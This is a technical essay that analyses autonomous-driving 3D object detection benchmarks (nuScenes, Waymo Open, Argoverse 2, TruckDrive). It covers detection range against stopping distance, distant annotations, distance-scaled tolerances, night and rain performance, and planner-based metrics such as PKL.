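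The 30-metre limit for cones and barriers looks particularly short, because both often mark roadworks on fast roads. At 80 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in 1.4 seconds and needs 72 metres to stop. Even if it only has to change lanes, that also takes several seconds.

### Traffic that is also moving

The formula treats the obstacle as stationary. *Far3Det* gives the example of a car turning left across oncoming traffic. If each vehicle is travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h), they approach each other at 113 km/h and close a 50-metre gap in 1.6 seconds.

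An ambulance on a side street is harder still. Suppose a car is heading for a crossroads at speed v, and an ambulance is approaching on the crossing road at speed u and will get there at the same moment. The last point at which the car can begin to react is its stopping distance d from the crossroads, which is T seconds away:

T = d/v = t + v/(2a)

At that moment the ambulance is uT metres from the crossroads. The straight line between the two vehicles is the long side of a right-angled triangle, so the detector needs a range of

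R = T × √(v² + u²)

For a car at 50 km/h and an ambulance at 80 km/h, T is 2.4 seconds under the firm-braking assumptions. The car is then 33 metres from the crossroads and the ambulance 53 metres, which puts them 63 metres apart. The car could easily have stopped for something standing in the road, but the ambulance is beyond the range of a 50-metre test. It would be within range only if the car were travelling at about 37 km/h or less.

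nuScenes drops ambulances at any distance, whereas Argoverse 2 would count this one in its "truck" class. Buildings often hide a side street until the last moment, however, and then a longer range would not help the detector.

### What the annotations contain beyond 50 metres

nuScenes has boxes beyond its evaluation range, so researchers could raise the limit. *Far3Det* examined how well that would work. The training scenes have 100,123 boxes between 50 and 80 metres from the car. That is 11% of the boxes within 80 metres, although this ring covers 61% of the area.

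Almost half of the distant boxes (45,050 of 100,123, or 45%) contain no lidar points. One of the study's tables labels the 100,123 as boxes with lidar points and lists the 45,050 as additional, which would make the share 31%. But the study's class-by-class counts of all distant annotations also add up to 100,123, so that number is almost certainly the total. In the validation scenes, the share is 46%. Within 50 metres, by the same counts, only about 12% of boxes are empty.

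The lidar's geometry explains part of this. The nuScenes lidar spreads 32 beams over about 41 degrees vertically. At 80 metres, neighbouring beams are nearly 1.9 metres apart, so a car can fit between two of them. The cameras do better at this distance. Fong and colleagues report that the front and side cameras have a 70-degree field of view and produce images 1,600 pixels wide, so an adult at 80 metres appears about 25 pixels tall.

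Distance only partly explains the missing lidar points. In the training scenes, the researchers judged only 23% of the distant boxes without lidar points to be in plain view. Other objects hid the rest, which happens easily across 50 metres of traffic.

Many distant objects also have no box. *Far3Det* therefore looks for scenes with reliable annotations, assuming that one annotator usually handled a whole scene and was consistent about distant objects. It checks 20 random frames from each of the 150 validation scenes and rejects a scene if any of those frames has more than two distant objects without boxes. Only 38 scenes pass, but they contain nearly half of the distant boxes.

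On these scenes, the lidar detector CenterPoint had an AP of 19.2 on cars between 50 and 80 metres, compared with 10.4 on the full validation set. Better annotations probably account for much of the difference. The selection may also have favoured open roads, where distant cars are easier to annotate and detect. The selection left very few examples of some classes, including only nine motorcycle boxes, so the main results cover cars, trucks and pedestrians.

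### Tolerances that grow with distance

The researchers suspected that the scoring rule was also too strict for distant objects. The nuScenes match limits are the same at every distance, and the loosest is 4 metres. A camera detector can find a car 70 metres away and get its direction right but misjudge its distance by 5 metres, and the detection then fails at every limit.

They tried two tolerances that grow with the distance d. One is linear:

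tolerance = d / 12.5

The other is quadratic, because the error of a distance estimated from two cameras grows roughly with the square of the distance:

tolerance = 0.25 + 0.0125d + 0.00125d²

The linear and quadratic rules both allow an error of 4 metres at a distance of 50 metres. At 20 metres, the linear rule allows 1.6 metres and the quadratic rule allows 1.0. At 80 metres, the linear rule allows 6.4 metres and the quadratic rule allows about 9.3. The quadratic rule is therefore stricter close to the car and more lenient far away. The table gives AP between 50 and 80 metres on the 38 selected scenes for CenterPoint and for FCOS3D, a camera detector.

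| Class and detector | nuScenes limits | Linear tolerance | Quadratic tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, lidar | 19.2 | 28.5 | 29.1 |
| Car, camera | 11.9 | 45.9 | 51.7 |
| Truck, lidar | 6.5 | 12.9 | 13.4 |
| Truck, camera | 3.2 | 13.4 | 18.0 |
| Pedestrian, lidar | 16.9 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| Pedestrian, camera | 4.4 | 16.6 | 20.5 |

The lidar detector leads on all three classes under the nuScenes limits, but the camera detector leads on all three with the quadratic tolerance. The change is large only for cars. For trucks, the two detectors score almost the same under the linear rule. The lidar detector's pedestrian scores hardly change, presumably because it either has enough points to place a person accurately or doesn't detect the person.

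For cars, even a fixed limit of 4 metres puts the camera detector ahead, with an AP of 37.0 against 28.1 for the lidar detector. The lidar detector leads on the average only because the average includes three stricter limits.

A circular tolerance also allows sideways errors, which can put a car in the wrong lane. The study therefore tried an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, pointing away from the vehicle. At 50 metres it allows an error of 5.7 metres in distance and 2.8 metres sideways. The camera detector's AP on distant cars fell from 45.9 to 38.8, so some of its errors were evidently sideways, but it stayed ahead of the lidar detector, whose AP remained at 28.5.

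Combining camera and lidar worked better than using either alone. MVP, which uses camera images to add artificial points to the lidar data, scored 70.6 on distant cars and 58.9 on distant pedestrians under the linear rule. It scored about 96 on both within 50 metres, so even the strongest type of detector in the study did much worse on distant objects.

*LET-3D-AP* (2022) introduced a similar idea for Waymo Open. Its metric, longitudinal error tolerant 3D average precision, allows errors only along the line of sight from the camera. The paper assumes that a camera detector's distance errors grow in proportion to distance, while its sideways errors stay about constant. The tolerance is therefore a percentage of the distance, with a minimum for nearby objects. At 10%, it is 5 metres for an object 50 metres away.

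The scoring program first checks that the distance error is within the tolerance. It then slides the predicted box along the line of sight to the point closest to the true centre, and measures the overlap there. Suppose a detector places a car 4.6 metres long at 53 metres when it is really at 50, with everything else correct. Before the slide, the boxes overlap by only 0.21, far below Waymo's usual requirement of 0.7. After it, they overlap completely, so the detection counts. The slide does not correct sideways errors, so if the box for a car 1.9 metres wide is 1 metre too far to the side, the overlap is still only 0.31.

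LET-3D-AP gives full credit for a detection that it has corrected in this way. A second version, LET-3D-APL, charges for the error through a factor called longitudinal affinity:

affinity = 1 − distance error / tolerance

In the example, the affinity is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For precision, the detection counts as 0.4 of a true positive and 0.6 of a false positive. Recall does not change, because the detector found the car. Waymo used this second version to rank entries in its 2022 challenge for camera detectors, which used 80 test recordings with the lidar data removed.

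With a 10% tolerance, the best camera detectors could outperform popular lidar detectors. *LET-3D-AP* suggests that existing camera detectors could therefore already surpass lidar detectors in practical use. The result does not establish this, because the metric corrects the camera detectors' main weakness, errors in estimated distance, using the objects' true positions, which a car on the road does not have. The result does show that the camera detectors found many objects that the ordinary score counted as misses.

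The effect of a distance error depends on how the vehicle uses the box. At 100 km/h, a 6-metre error is about 0.2 seconds of travel, which would rarely change a decision to begin slowing for a car 80 metres ahead. Distance errors are a bigger problem when estimating speed. If a program estimates speed from two positions half a second apart, and one is 3 metres too far and the other 3 metres too near, the estimate is off by 12 metres per second (43 km/h). A box that is 5 metres too far away can delay braking, while one that is 5 metres too near usually makes the car brake early. Both tolerance schemes treat those two errors alike, unlike some metrics based on the vehicle's planned path.

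### The computing cost of a longer range

Developers also have a practical reason to limit range. Many lidar detectors divide the ground around the car into a square grid and process it like an image, so the number of cells grows with the square of the range. With cells 12.5 centimetres wide, a grid that reaches 50 metres in every direction has 640,000 cells, and one that reaches 150 metres has 5.8 million.

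A developer can offset this with larger cells, but they capture less detail. In their range study on Argoverse 2, Peri and colleagues trained versions of PointPillars with different combinations of range and cell size. The results are Argoverse's combined scores, out of 100.

| Training range | Cell width | 0–50 m | 50–100 m | 100–150 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 12.5 cm | 31.5 | – | – |
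| 100 m | 25 cm | 26.9 | 13.1 | – |
| 150 m | 50 cm | 16.9 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

Extending the range to 150 metres with coarse cells nearly halved the score close to the car, where detection is most urgent. Over the full 150 metres, both this detector and CenterPoint did best when trained to 100 metres, while a third, CBGS, did best when trained to only 50. Peri and colleagues conclude that a single detector on a fixed computing budget should "give up" on distant objects, and suggest that this works because the dataset has fewer annotations at long range.

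A test that reaches 150 metres but pools all distances can still favour a detector that performs poorly over the last 50. To make distant objects count, a benchmark has to raise its limit and also report results for those objects separately, as Waymo does with its distance bands.

Three detectors, each covering one distance band, were together more accurate than a single PointPillars detector but took almost three times as long. The researchers then ran the two longer-range detectors only at every other time step, and in between moved each distant box forward at its estimated speed. This cut the average from three detector runs per step to two, saving a third of the time.

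The shortcut of predicting an object's position from an earlier frame caused little loss of accuracy. The prediction was sometimes better than a fresh detection because the object had been closer to the car in the earlier frame. The steps were half a second apart, so a vehicle that first appears far away may not get its first box until half a second later. Two vehicles approaching each other at a combined 200 km/h come 28 metres closer in that time.

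Specialising the training for distant objects made the detector worse at detecting them. When Peri and colleagues removed everything within 50 metres from the training data, the score for 50 to 100 metres fell from 13.1 to 9.6. Showing the detector distant objects more often, partly by pasting extra ones into the scenes, lowered the score to 7.7. Learning to recognise nearby cars evidently helps a detector recognise distant ones.

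The study also shows that a good score at short range may not carry over to longer range. CenterPoint, trained to 100 metres, worked well at 150 metres without retraining. TransFusion did well at its training range but dropped to almost zero at any other, which the researchers suspect is due to the way it encodes position. A team that picked TransFusion for its results within 50 metres could not simply extend its range for faster roads.

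### Results from a highway truck

TruckDrive, published in March 2026, provides results at the distances needed for driving a truck. The truck that recorded the data reached 130 km/h and carried seven long-range lidars, which also measure how fast each point is approaching or receding. Ghilotti and colleagues trained three existing detectors on the data and reported their mAP by distance.

| Detector | Sensors | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | All distances |
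| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far3D | camera | 35.5 | 11.1 | 0.3 | 14.0 |
| TransFusion-L | lidar | 30.1 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 25.2 |
| BEVFusion | camera and lidar | 32.3 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 26.5 |

The camera detector is the best of the three within 50 metres, so a test that ended there would rank it first. But it is almost useless beyond 150 metres, and would be by far the worst choice for a loaded truck travelling at 120 km/h, which needs about 192 metres to stop.

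The paper summarises these results as a failure of current detectors to generalise beyond 150 metres, with drops of 31% to 99%. The table supports this for the camera detector, which loses 99% of its score between the nearest and farthest bands. The lidar detector loses 26% and the fusion detector 30%, but nearly all of each loss occurs between the nearest band and the 50–150 metre band. The lidar detector's scores at 50–150 and 150–250 metres are identical to two decimal places (22.25), which could be a copying error, but the fusion detector's score also hardly changes between those bands.

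Their long-range mAP of about 22 would be poor on any of the older benchmarks, and so would the 30 to 36 that the detectors reached within 50 metres. TruckDrive's traffic signs and road obstructions may be harder to detect than the nuScenes classes. The results suggest highway detection is difficult at every distance, not only beyond 150 metres.

The camera images contain more information than the camera detector's score suggests. DINO, a detector that only draws 2D boxes in the image, had an mAP of 43.2 at 150 to 250 metres. Estimating distance was much harder. In that band, the best method using a pair of cameras was off by about 20 metres on average, and the best single-camera method by 28. The 10% tolerance of *LET-3D-AP* would be 20 metres at a distance of 200 metres, so many of these estimates would fail even under that metric.

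Computing limits also contributed. Ghilotti and colleagues say that the camera methods had to shrink the 8-megapixel images threefold, which removes detail needed to perceive distant objects. UniAD, which plans a path from sensor data, divided an area 250 metres on each side into a grid of 200 by 200 cells. Each cell was 1.25 metres wide, larger than most debris that a truck would need to avoid.

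Most of the paper's authors, including Ghilotti, work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and one is its head of AI. The company benefits if researchers turn from city streets to highways, so the paper's claim that existing datasets are inadequate deserves some caution. But anyone would calculate the same stopping distances, and the published table is less dramatic than the paper's summary of it.

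### City taxis and faster roads

The short limits made more sense for the vehicles that nuScenes was built around. According to Fong and colleagues, nuTonomy (now Motional) began a pilot taxi service in a Singapore business district in 2016 and later recorded the dataset with the same vehicles. They write that nuScenes reflects the conditions those taxis met, mostly dense city streets. Ghilotti and colleagues find that speeds in the urban datasets they compared stay below 75 km/h.

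At 50 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes firmly stops in 33 metres, which is well within the nuScenes limits for vehicles and pedestrians but slightly beyond the limit for cones and barriers. On a wet road, with braking at 3.5 m/s², it stops in 41 metres, just past the limit for pedestrians. The ranges are therefore about right for stopping a slow city taxi, but they leave little margin.

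These distance limits are less adequate for planning ahead. Ghilotti and colleagues say that modern planning software plans 5 to 10 seconds ahead, and that short-range perception is enough for this in cities. At 50 km/h, a car travels 69 metres in 5 seconds, which is within the annotated range of Waymo Open but beyond the 50-metre limit of nuScenes.

Waymo's robotaxis now use highways in some cities, and the defence fails there. A car at 65 mph (105 km/h) needs about 113 metres to stop under the firm-braking assumptions, but the 3D boxes in Waymo Open extend only to 75 metres. The public benchmark therefore can't show whether a detector would find a stationary car in time at that speed. Waymo may well have its own longer-range tests, but outsiders can't judge those from the leaderboard.

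Annotators can label distant objects even where lidar has no returns. For *R4D* (2022), a study of how well cameras can estimate distance, they labelled vehicles up to 300 metres away in a dataset built on Waymo Open. They started with boxes within lidar range and extended them outwards using rough positions from radar, requiring vehicles to move smoothly to keep the boxes consistent. This produced about 198,000 long-range vehicle labels in about 52,600 images. The labels cover only vehicles, so a driver standing beside a broken-down car 200 metres ahead would still have no box.

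## What is left in the test, and what the headline score shows

Rules on object type, visibility and distance apply to the same frame and together can remove a large part of it. The part removed varies by benchmark.

### One street under three sets of rules

Suppose a car is driving along a city street with ten objects around it. The table shows the class in which each benchmark scores each object, or why the benchmark leaves it out. All ten objects are on the road or within five metres of it, so they would have boxes in Argoverse 2. A bus shelter hides half of the child. A hedge hides most of the second car, which appears on camera and gives one radar return but no lidar returns.

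| Object | nuScenes | Waymo Open | Argoverse 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, 12 m | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Car, 15 m | car | vehicle | regular vehicle |
| Child, 20 m, half hidden, four lidar points | pedestrian | pedestrian (LEVEL_2) | pedestrian |
| Cyclist, 30 m | bicycle | cyclist | bicyclist |
| Traffic cone, 20 m | traffic cone | no (type) | construction cone |
| Car, 35 m, no lidar points | car | no (visibility) | unclear |
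| Wheelchair user, 25 m | no (type) | probably pedestrian | wheelchair |
| Ambulance, 45 m | no (type) | vehicle | truck |
| Pedestrian, 48 m | no (distance) | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Box truck, 90 m | no (distance) | no (distance) | box truck |
| **Objects scored** | **6** | **7** | **9 or 10** |

Waymo's scoring rules do not mention wheelchairs, but a wheelchair user would most likely count as a pedestrian. Argoverse has one class for wheelchairs and another for people riding on wheeled devices, so the wheelchair user may have two boxes there, which the table counts as one object. It is unclear whether Argoverse scores the hidden car, because its published rules give no minimum number of lidar points. The truck is well beyond 75 metres, where Waymo's boxes end. *What Matters in Range View 3D Object Detection* (2024) gives a maximum evaluation range of about 80 metres, and the truck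 is beyond that too.

Only the adult, the nearer car, the child and the cyclist are in all three tests. nuScenes scores the traffic cone but not the ambulance or the wheelchair user. Argoverse 2 keeps almost everything, but a distant truck has little weight in its pooled score. According to Wilson and colleagues, about 14% of the Argoverse 2 boxes are more than 75 metres away, compared with less than 1% in Waymo Open and nuScenes.

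### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose two detectors process this frame. Detector X finds everything except the car behind the hedge. Detector Y finds that car but misses the child, the wheelchair user, the ambulance, the distant pedestrian and the truck. Neither draws a box where there is no object.

For simplicity, this example ignores boxes on objects that a benchmark does not score. AP for a class is then the share of its objects that the detector finds, and the score is the average AP over the classes in the frame. In nuScenes, X finds one of two cars and everything in the other three classes, so its mAP is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 87.5%. Y finds both cars but only one of two pedestrians, so its mAP is the same.

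| | Detector X | Detector Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects found | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| nuScenes | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Waymo Open | 100% | 58% |
| Argoverse 2 | 93% or 100% | 48% |

X could score lower than Y in nuScenes, because X's box on the wheelchair user counts as a false pedestrian detection. If that box had a higher confidence score than X's boxes on the adult and the child, X's pedestrian AP would fall from 100% to 58% and its mAP to 77%.

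Real detectors rarely differ this much, since one that reliably finds scored pedestrians will usually find a pedestrian just outside the range too. But very different detectors can have nearly equal mAP, as PointPillars and MonoDIS did. Besides differing on cars, pedestrians and bicycles, they differed on traffic cones, where MonoDIS had an AP of 49% and PointPillars 31%.

The score for a single class can also depend heavily on which boxes are counted. When Caesar and colleagues counted only boxes on mapped roads and pavements, PointPillars' AP on bicycles rose from 1% to 30%. They think this is because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and hard to see. The 1% therefore exaggerates how badly PointPillars detected bicycles in traffic, although 30% is still poor.

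Even when a benchmark scores many classes, the average can hide very low scores on some of them. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) lists results for the lidar detector CenterPoint on all 26 Argoverse 2 classes. The mean AP is 22.0, but the detector scores 67.6 on regular vehicles, 46.5 on pedestrians and 0.5 on both wheelchairs and strollers. Perfect detection of wheelchairs would raise the mean by less than four points, about as much as improving each of the other 25 classes by four points.

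### Choosing which minutes of driving to keep

A dataset's makers choose which recordings to include before any of these rules apply. The nuScenes team first picked 84 recordings by hand (83 by Fong and colleagues' count), covering 14.8 hours and 242 kilometres at an average of 16 km/h. It then selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from these recordings, or about 5.5 hours in total.

The team favoured busy junctions, construction sites, jaywalkers and unusual manoeuvres, and most of the data comes from intersections. It also discarded scenes in which the camera and lidar data did not line up well enough. Because much of driving is uneventful, Wilson and colleagues chose the Argoverse 2 scenes in a similar way, looking for crowds, under-represented objects and notable weather.

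Choosing difficult scenes makes sense for comparing detectors, since an empty road would hardly separate them. But the resulting miss rate does not apply to ordinary driving. The nuScenes scenes make up 37% of the recorded time. If objects were spread evenly over that time, the miss rate for all of it would be

miss rate = 0.37 × miss rate in kept scenes + 0.63 × miss rate in discarded driving

A detector that misses 10% of objects in the kept scenes would miss 5% overall if it missed 2% in the discarded driving, and 11% if it missed 12% there. The lower figure seems more likely, because the discarded stretches were probably quieter. But they also include the scenes with poorly aligned sensors, where a detector that combines camera and lidar data might do worse. Even a score on all 14.8 hours would not describe typical driving, because the team also chose the routes and the recordings.

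nuImages, the companion dataset of camera images, offers a better model. Its creators selected about 75% of the images for difficulty, with a focus on rare classes and bad conditions, and drew the other 25% uniformly so that the dataset would stay representative. A detection benchmark could likewise rank detectors on hard scenes and use a random sample to estimate how often they fail in everyday traffic.

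### Night and rain

Night scenes make up 11.6% of the nuScenes keyframes and rain scenes 19.4%. Caesar and colleagues measured how much lower the mAP of three early detectors was on parts of the validation set than on the whole set.

| Detector | Night | Rain | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointPillars (lidar) | 36% | 6% | 1% |
| OFT (camera) | 55% | 10% | 6% |
| MonoDIS (camera) | 58% | 3% gain | 8% |

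The small effect of rain is hard to interpret, because nuScenes counts a scene as rainy whenever there are drops on the windscreen, even if the rain has stopped. The night results also have weaknesses, because Caesar and colleagues note that night scenes contain very few objects and that annotators find poorly visible objects harder to label. Averaging could also add to the drop at night. If the night scenes contained no objects of some class and the program still included that class in the mean, the class would contribute zero however good the detector was.

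The choice of classes can also hide a drop in performance at night. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, gives results for seven classes by day but only four of them at night. Over those four classes, CenterPoint and BEVFusion both score lower at night than by day. Their published averages are slightly higher at night because the daytime averages include the other three classes.

| Detector | Day, seven classes | Night, four classes | Day, same four classes | Drop at night, same classes |
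| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 76 | 78 | 89 | 13% |
| BEVFusion (camera and lidar) | 75 | 78 | 86 | 10% |
| PETR (camera) | 37 | 33 | 46 | 29% |

Most of the loss for CenterPoint and BEVFusion comes from one class, on which their AP roughly halves. PETR's AP on that class falls from 39 to 1.

These drops are much smaller than the 36% to 58% in the early nuScenes test, but that does not prove that detectors have improved at night. The roads, sensors and classes differ, and *WorkIng* compares night with day, whereas Caesar and colleagues compared night with the whole validation set. In both tests, darkness hurt camera detectors most, as expected, because lidar supplies its own light.

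Other recent papers support the same conclusion in less detail. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares clear weather, fog, rain and night, and finds detection least stable at night. In its night-time example, the detector finds a nearby vehicle but misses pedestrians and buses. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) reports nuScenes results separately for day, rain and night, and its camera detector beats an older one, Sparse4Dv3, in all three.

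Poor performance at night barely affects a pooled nuScenes score. Suppose 10% of keyframes are from night scenes and each contains, on average, half as many objects as a daytime keyframe, so that about 5% of all objects are in night scenes. A detector with 90% recall by day and 45% at night would have an overall recall of 87.6%, only 2.4 points below its daytime figure.

The nuScenes validation set also has too few night scenes to reliably rank methods that perform similarly. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026), which estimates distances from radar and camera data, counts 587 night keyframes in the set and 5,282 day keyframes. At about 40 keyframes per scene, the night keyframes come from only about 15 scenes. The paper's method beats its rivals by day, but whether it beats one of them, TacoDepth, at night depends on the random seed used in training. A benchmark that reported a separate night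 score would therefore need more night driving data.

### Testing on the streets used for training

The nuScenes training, validation and test scenes come from the same districts of Boston and Singapore. Fong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, and 40% in Argoverse 2, are less than 5 metres from a training sample.

They defend the overlap for detection because nuScenes was built around robotaxis that operate in a fixed area, and they consider it acceptable, even desirable, for a detector to fit that area closely. They take the opposite view for mapping software. One network meant to work out how lanes connect had learned to rely on patterns on nearby buildings. Other researchers have since made mapping splits without overlap.

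The defence works for a taxi that stays where its developers collected the training data. It does not support claims about other cities, where the objects and their frequencies can differ. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common in Miami as in Detroit. The small drops for Singapore in the table above do not show how the detectors would perform in a new city either, because they had trained on scenes from Singapore, which supplies 45% of the nuScenes keyframes.

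Fong and colleagues also compared validation and test results for 32 detection methods on three datasets.

| Dataset | Median gap in mAP | Correlation between validation and test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | 1.6% | 99.7% |
| Waymo Open | 3.8% | 89.8% |
| KITTI | 3.6% | 82.4% |

The match is this close partly because the nuScenes team tried many ways of dividing its recordings and kept the one that best balanced night, rain and ordinary conditions, as well as the two cities. A detector that scores higher than another on the validation scenes should therefore also score higher on the test scenes, unless their scores are very close.

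The correlations are weaker evidence of this than the gaps, because a correlation depends on how widely the scores are spread. Suppose each method's test score equals its validation score plus a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation would be 99.7% if validation scores were spread evenly between 30 and 75, but 82% if they were spread evenly between 70 and 75. KITTI's lower figure could therefore mean that its methods had more similar scores. Even a correlation of 99.7% does not guarantee a stable order among the top few entries.

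Neither number measures how well a detector would do elsewhere. If its score fell from 70 to 50 in a new city, the gap between its validation and test scores would still be small, because both sets come from the same cities as the training data. Researchers could measure such a drop with existing annotations by training a detector only on Boston scenes and scoring it in Singapore, where traffic drives on the other side of the road. They would have to compare it with a detector trained on the same total number of scenes, drawn from both cities, because otherwise part of the drop could come from having less training data.

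### One number or many

KITTI reports results in separate tables, which led most authors to compare only cars at the moderate difficulty level. The nuScenes team chose a single score, NDS, to prevent this. Breakdowns by class, distance and confidence exist, but the team keeps them out of the main metric and the default leaderboard view to reduce complexity.

The worry about selective reporting is justified. KITTI's three object types and three difficulty levels give nine results. If chance alone decided each result between two equally good detectors, the first would lead in at least one with a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁹, or 99.8%. The real figure is lower because the difficulty levels share objects. But even with three independent results it would be 87.5%, so researchers can nearly always find a result in which their new method leads.

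Fong and colleagues also argue that NDS is easy to break down, which is true for classes and types of error because NDS is a weighted sum of averages over classes. It is not easy to break down by distance, visibility or time of day, because AP pools all detections of a class. A high-confidence false alarm at 45 metres can therefore lower the precision credited to a correct detection at 10 metres, and the AP for all distances is not the average of the APs for each distance band. Calculating separate results for these conditions requires the detector's boxes and the annotations, and the nuScenes team keeps the test annotations private.

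Headline scores are also comparable only if entrants work under the same conditions. Fong and colleagues criticise Waymo's leaderboard for letting entrants use any number of past and future frames, although Waymo's current detection rules forbid future ones. nuScenes has stricter limits on past frames, but about 20% of its entries use external data, so readers have to use the leaderboard's filter to compare entries made under the same conditions.

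I think the nuScenes team was right to rank entries by one score but should not have hidden the other results. The leaderboard could keep NDS as its ranking and show the same few extra results for every entry by default, such as recall at night, recall on pedestrians in the lowest visibility band, and the number of distinct objects each figure is based on. Authors could still quote their best result in a paper, but readers could easily check the others. On the invented street, detectors X and Y both score 87.5%, but a column for half-hidden pedestrians would show 100% for X and 0% for Y.

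## Metrics that weigh errors by their effect on driving

Separate results would show which groups of objects a detector misses, but every object within a group would still count equally. AP does not depend on where an object is relative to the vehicle's path. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement 20 metres behind the vehicle lowers recall as much as missing one in the road 20 metres ahead. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle may lower recall less than either, but only because the car class contains more objects.

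Some proposed replacement metrics compare the paths a vehicle would plan with and without the detector's errors. Others measure how accurately the detector locates the nearest side of an object, or give more weight to objects the vehicle could soon hit.

### Comparing planned paths

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduced the planning KL-divergence (PKL). The metric relies on a planner, here a neural network trained on 1.2 million nuScenes trajectories to predict where cars tend to drive next. The planner takes in part of the map and the boxes from the previous two seconds. It divides the ground into cells 0.3 metres wide and estimates how likely the car is to be in each cell at 16 moments over the next four seconds.

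The scoring program runs the planner once with the annotated objects, which gives the probabilities P, and once with the detector's boxes, which gives Q. It then adds up the difference over all cells and all 16 moments:

PKL = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

A detector whose output matches the annotations scores zero, and higher values are worse. Suppose there is only one future moment and two cells, one before a pedestrian crossing and one beyond it. With an annotated pedestrian on the crossing, the planner gives a 90% chance that the car stops before it. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that chance falls to 10%, and

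PKL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76

If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle, the chance of stopping might change from 90% to 88%, which gives a PKL of 0.002. The PKL for the missed pedestrian is almost 900 times as high, although nobody set a weight by hand.

When Philion and colleagues removed annotated vehicles, PKL rose most if the vehicles were close or fast, while NDS hardly changed. They also showed paid online workers pairs of errors on which NDS and PKL disagreed, and asked which error was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers chose the error that had the worse PKL score. This suggests that PKL matches people's intuitions better than NDS does, but not that it predicts accidents. Some workers' comments showed that they had not understood the difference between a missed object and a false alarm.

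### What PKL leaves out

The planner's grid reaches 60 metres ahead of the car but only 17 metres behind it, so an ambulance approaching from 25 metres behind cannot affect the score. The planner also does not receive the car's route, so it may not predict correctly whether the car will turn left or right at a junction.

nuScenes has measured PKL since 2020, according to Fong and colleagues, but still uses NDS as its main metric. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, calculated PKL for every entry submitted to the detection challenge. Its ranking agreed closely with mAP overall, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Among entries with an mAP above 45%, the correlation was only 0.47, so switching to PKL would reorder the top of the leaderboard.

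PKL also depends on the confidence threshold, because a planner needs a definite list of objects. These are the median PKL values of two lidar detectors at different thresholds for cars:

| Threshold | Megvii | Noah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 2.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Megvii's detector is better at the two lower thresholds and Noah at the two higher ones. Guo and colleagues made the comparison fairer by choosing the threshold for each detector and class that best balanced precision and recall. A real vehicle also needs a threshold, so sensitivity to that choice is a problem for the developer as well as the metric.

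PKL also reflects how hard the driving situation is, not only how good the detector is, so comparing day and night scores can mislead. MonoDIS, the camera detector, had an mAP of 30% on all test scenes and 8% at night, but its PKL improved from 1.79 to 1.22. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, particularly pedestrians.

They mostly reported the median over keyframes to limit the influence of outliers, which makes the results more stable. But the median doesn't change when the worst keyframes, which matter most for safety, get even worse. Extreme errors can also disrupt the planner, so that PKL falls as errors are added. When Guo and colleagues put a ring of false cars 3 metres from the vehicle, PKL was 217 for ten cars but 179 for thirty.

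A serious error may also leave the planned path unchanged. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a scene in which false objects close to the car greatly changed the planner's estimated costs but hardly changed what the car did. The error barely affected the PKL score. It did affect the paper's own metric, TIP, because TIP compares the costs of possible actions as well as the chosen one. However, TIP needs a planner that assigns explicit costs, and many neural planners do not assign them.

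### Measuring the side that the vehicle might hit

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, avoided using a learned planner. Their support distance error is based on two distances from the vehicle to the nearest part of an object. The lateral distance is how far the object is from the line along which the vehicle is heading. The longitudinal distance is how far ahead or behind it is. The program calculates both for the true shape and for the detector's box, and takes the larger error:

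support distance error = max(|lateral error|, |longitudinal error|)

Suppose a car 4.6 metres long and 1.9 metres wide is parked ahead, just to the right of the lane, and a detector places its box 30 centimetres too far to the left. The overlap is 0.73, which passes Waymo's limit of 0.7, but the support distance error is 30 centimetres, which fails the 20-centimetre limit that Deng and colleagues use. A planner might brake because the box sticks out into the lane. Another box with the correct near end that extends 2.1 metres too far at the far end has a support distance error of zero, but it fails Waymo's test because its overlap is 0.69.

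The researchers, all employees of Waymo's parent company Alphabet, tested whether the new measure, support distance error, is a better indicator of collisions than overlap. They enlarged the outline of the recording vehicle by 80% and looked for objects that touched it, according to either the lidar data or a detector called PV-RCNN. The average overlap was 0.90 whether both sources showed a collision or only one did. The average support distance error was 11 centimetres when both showed a collision and 16 when only one did, so it distinguished the two cases at least partly.

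They also used the measure to calculate AP, with each object weighted by 1/d³, where d is its distance from the vehicle. This changed the ranking of four lidar detectors:

| Detector | AP by overlap | Distance-weighted AP by support distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5F-MVF++ | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| MVF++ | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| PV-RCNN | 79.7 | 80.8 |
| PointPillars | 72.0 | 81.7 |

PointPillars moved from last place to third because it located nearby objects well. However, the metric gives a stopped car 50 metres ahead a thousandth of the weight of a car 5 metres away in the next lane. At 64 km/h, a vehicle that takes one second to react and then brakes firmly has to respond to the stopped car at that distance to avoid hitting it. The weighting therefore suits parking and slow traffic better than fast roads.

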